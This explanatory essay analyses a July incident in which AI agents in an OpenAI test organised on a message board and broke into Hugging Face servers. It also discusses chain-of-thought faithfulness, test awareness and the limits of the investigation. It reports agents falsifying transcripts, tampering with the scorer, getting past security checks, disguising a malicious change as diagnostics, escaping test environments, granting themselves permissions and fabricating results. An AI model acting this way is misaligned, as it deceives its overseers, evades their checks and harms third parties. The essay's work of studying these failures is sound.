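Much of what we know about the July agents' motives comes from their chains of thought. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe research that shows how much this kind of reasoning can leave out. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, for example hidden in the question's metadata. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20–30% of cases. (A later passage in *Lessons from a Chimp* reverses this figure, apparently by mistake.)

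A motive that is missing from the reasoning may therefore still have influenced the agent. In 21 of the 100 tagged transcripts, the agent gave helping its peers as a reason for joining. The real number would be about 84 if agents wrote down such a motive only a quarter of the time, but there is no good reason to think that the rate for hints applies here. Long plans should also be harder to leave out than reasons, because a model can use a hint without writing anything, while an agent that plans over many hours has little memory other than its text and has to write down most of its plan.

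Even when an agent's reasoning states a motive, the agent may have already made its choice, and what it writes just before acting may partly be an explanation of that choice. In the maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues (2026), the move the model would have made if interrupted usually stopped changing well before the model wrote down a decision.

Training can make the problem worse. Summerfield and colleagues mention models that seemed to have learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning after developers monitored it to prevent cheating. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, and Wijk and colleagues suspect this is one reason the July agents didn't seem to worry about a scorer reading theirs. A search of all the transcripts found no agents that shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer.

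We normally trust what agents do over what they say. That order is partly reversed here, because some of these agents falsified the record of their actions while openly describing in their reasoning how they did it. They also wrote openly about cheating and getting past automatic security checks, so the fact that they rarely wrote about hiding from people is some evidence that they rarely intended to. It would be much weaker evidence in a model that had learned to be careful about what it wrote.

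A stated motive is more convincing if it predicts what the agent does next, especially when that action is to the agent's disadvantage. The agent that planned to email a dataset's owner meets this standard, because it wrote that it would ask the others first and then dropped the plan after a veto. The investigators have only KAM1196A's reasoning as evidence for its promise to crash its own target.

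### Agents that know they are in a test

Researchers have shown that models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object to calling this awareness of being tested. They point out that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

This objection is weak for the July agents, which had read the paper about their own test, argued about how its scorer worked, and changed their behaviour as a result. Someone who saw only that many of them avoided looking at the calculated flag might have taken this for honesty.

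An agent that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or worse because it assumes that nothing in the test is real. The second possibility doesn't explain the July agents' behaviour very well, because some wrote that the breach at Hugging Face was real, and one hesitated to send an email partly because a real researcher would receive it.

The agents' behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they would behave in ordinary work. The scorer, which preoccupied them most, existed only because they were being tested. An agent that writes software for a customer faces other checks, such as automatic tests and human reviewers, and it might treat those the same way. Experimenters could set the same job with and without obvious signs of a test. If agents broke in equally often in both versions, their awareness of the test would probably not be the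 cause. A difference would be harder to interpret, because some agents might have recognised the disguised version as a test.

### The limits of the July investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators searched for team structures and large joint projects but didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis.

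The investigators had some reason to worry that the AI readers were too generous to the July agents. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it harmless diagnostics. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to check, it replied that the first may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators didn't catch any reader lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if one had.

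People can also see more organisation than there is. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of a large project, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

Some results depend on the criteria used to classify behaviour. The investigators report that at least 20% of the agents were interested in falsifying their transcripts, but looser criteria, which also counted some other tampering with the scorer, had given about 50%.

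The records also have gaps and forgeries. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified results. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause, because the command never ran. All the forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. Their search missed at least one case, by the agent that had founded the board, and a careful forgery would be harder to find. Agents had administrator access to the system behind the board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages. They could have deleted some messages first, though the investigators think this unlikely.

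The evidence about the board is close to complete, so we can be fairly confident about which agent wrote each message, though less confident about why. The first 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the messages about the attack. With the larger set of transcripts, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action in which an agent wrote them, and linked another six to an agent in the set.

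OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators say that, except where noted, the removed details were not important to their conclusions. They also admit that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by its claims. They had agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not have tested the last question on the main model anyway, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

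### The case against reading goals into behaviour

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers don't want. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers recorded such moments with delight but never asked how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and repeatedly requested an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

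Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in studies of AI. Many people have repeated the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing. In a study of models that cheat at chess, one model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, which is solid evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

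They also think menacing stories can make ordinary confusion look sinister. If researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, it will sometimes keep going. A model that has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that dangerous. A model can also play many roles, just as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without becoming likely to hurt anyone after the show.

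Part of this criticism does not apply to the July incident, because nobody wrote a story in which breaking into Hugging Face was the solution, and the agents' instructions prohibited it. The rest applies fairly well, since there was no control group, AI readers selected many of the most memorable anecdotes, and words such as "altruistic" came from the agents. The comparison with an actor also has some support, because the tendency to break in fell sharply when OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its products.

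Rajcic and Søgaard raise the more basic objection that standard measures of goal-directedness treat an agent as if nobody else's decisions affected what it wants. Once agents influence each other, a model of one agent has to include what it believes about the others, what they believe about it, and so on. The calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out, even for two mice, and the message board had about 1,200 agents. They add that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent, since the method may be at fault.

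We can often predict harm without settling what an agent really wants, and this is the best reply to both critiques. Whether an agent entered Hugging Face's servers to pass its test, to help its peers or because it was playing the part of a hacker, it copied the same data. A company can expect trouble when agents have impossible tasks, large budgets, a route to the internet and a way to recruit each other. It can remove any of these conditions without first working out what the agents' goals are.

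This reply works only while conditions stay roughly the same. When a company closes the route that agents used last time, it needs to know whether they will give up or look for another, and the competing explanations lead to different predictions. An experiment can test these predictions, provided that each side commits to its own beforehand, because a goal fitted to the behaviour afterwards can explain anything. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every situation a company cares about, the company does not need to choose between them. Summerfield and colleagues could accept most of this. They say they want stricter methods because they take the risks seriously.

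### One incident or a pattern?

Agents had acted against their instructions before the July attack. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of them, agents escaped from closed-off test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results or tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and confidential information for the report.

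These incidents are good evidence that such behaviour was not peculiar to one test, but we can't estimate how common it is without knowing how many runs they came from. Forty-four incidents would be about one in 230 if there were 10,000 runs, and about one in 230,000 if there were 10 million. The count also depends on how hard each company looked, and several incidents involving one model would be weaker evidence than the same number from different models. Saying that a model acted "deliberately" is a judgement about its motives, and it faces the same difficulties as the judgements about July.

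The 44 incidents may also have different causes. An agent that makes up a result and one that escapes from its test environment may both be pursuing a good score, but the first may instead have made an unnoticed error. To show that the two behaviours share a cause, researchers would have to find a change, such as rewarding honest reports of failure, that reduces both.

There is more specific evidence of a pattern in how agents communicate. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards without permission since at least May. Agents from other companies have reportedly set up such boards in other incidents. These reports make it less likely that the July board was just one agent's one-off idea. Another board would not necessarily lead to another attack, because the July attack also required impossible tasks, exposed passwords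 and a mistaken belief about the scorer.
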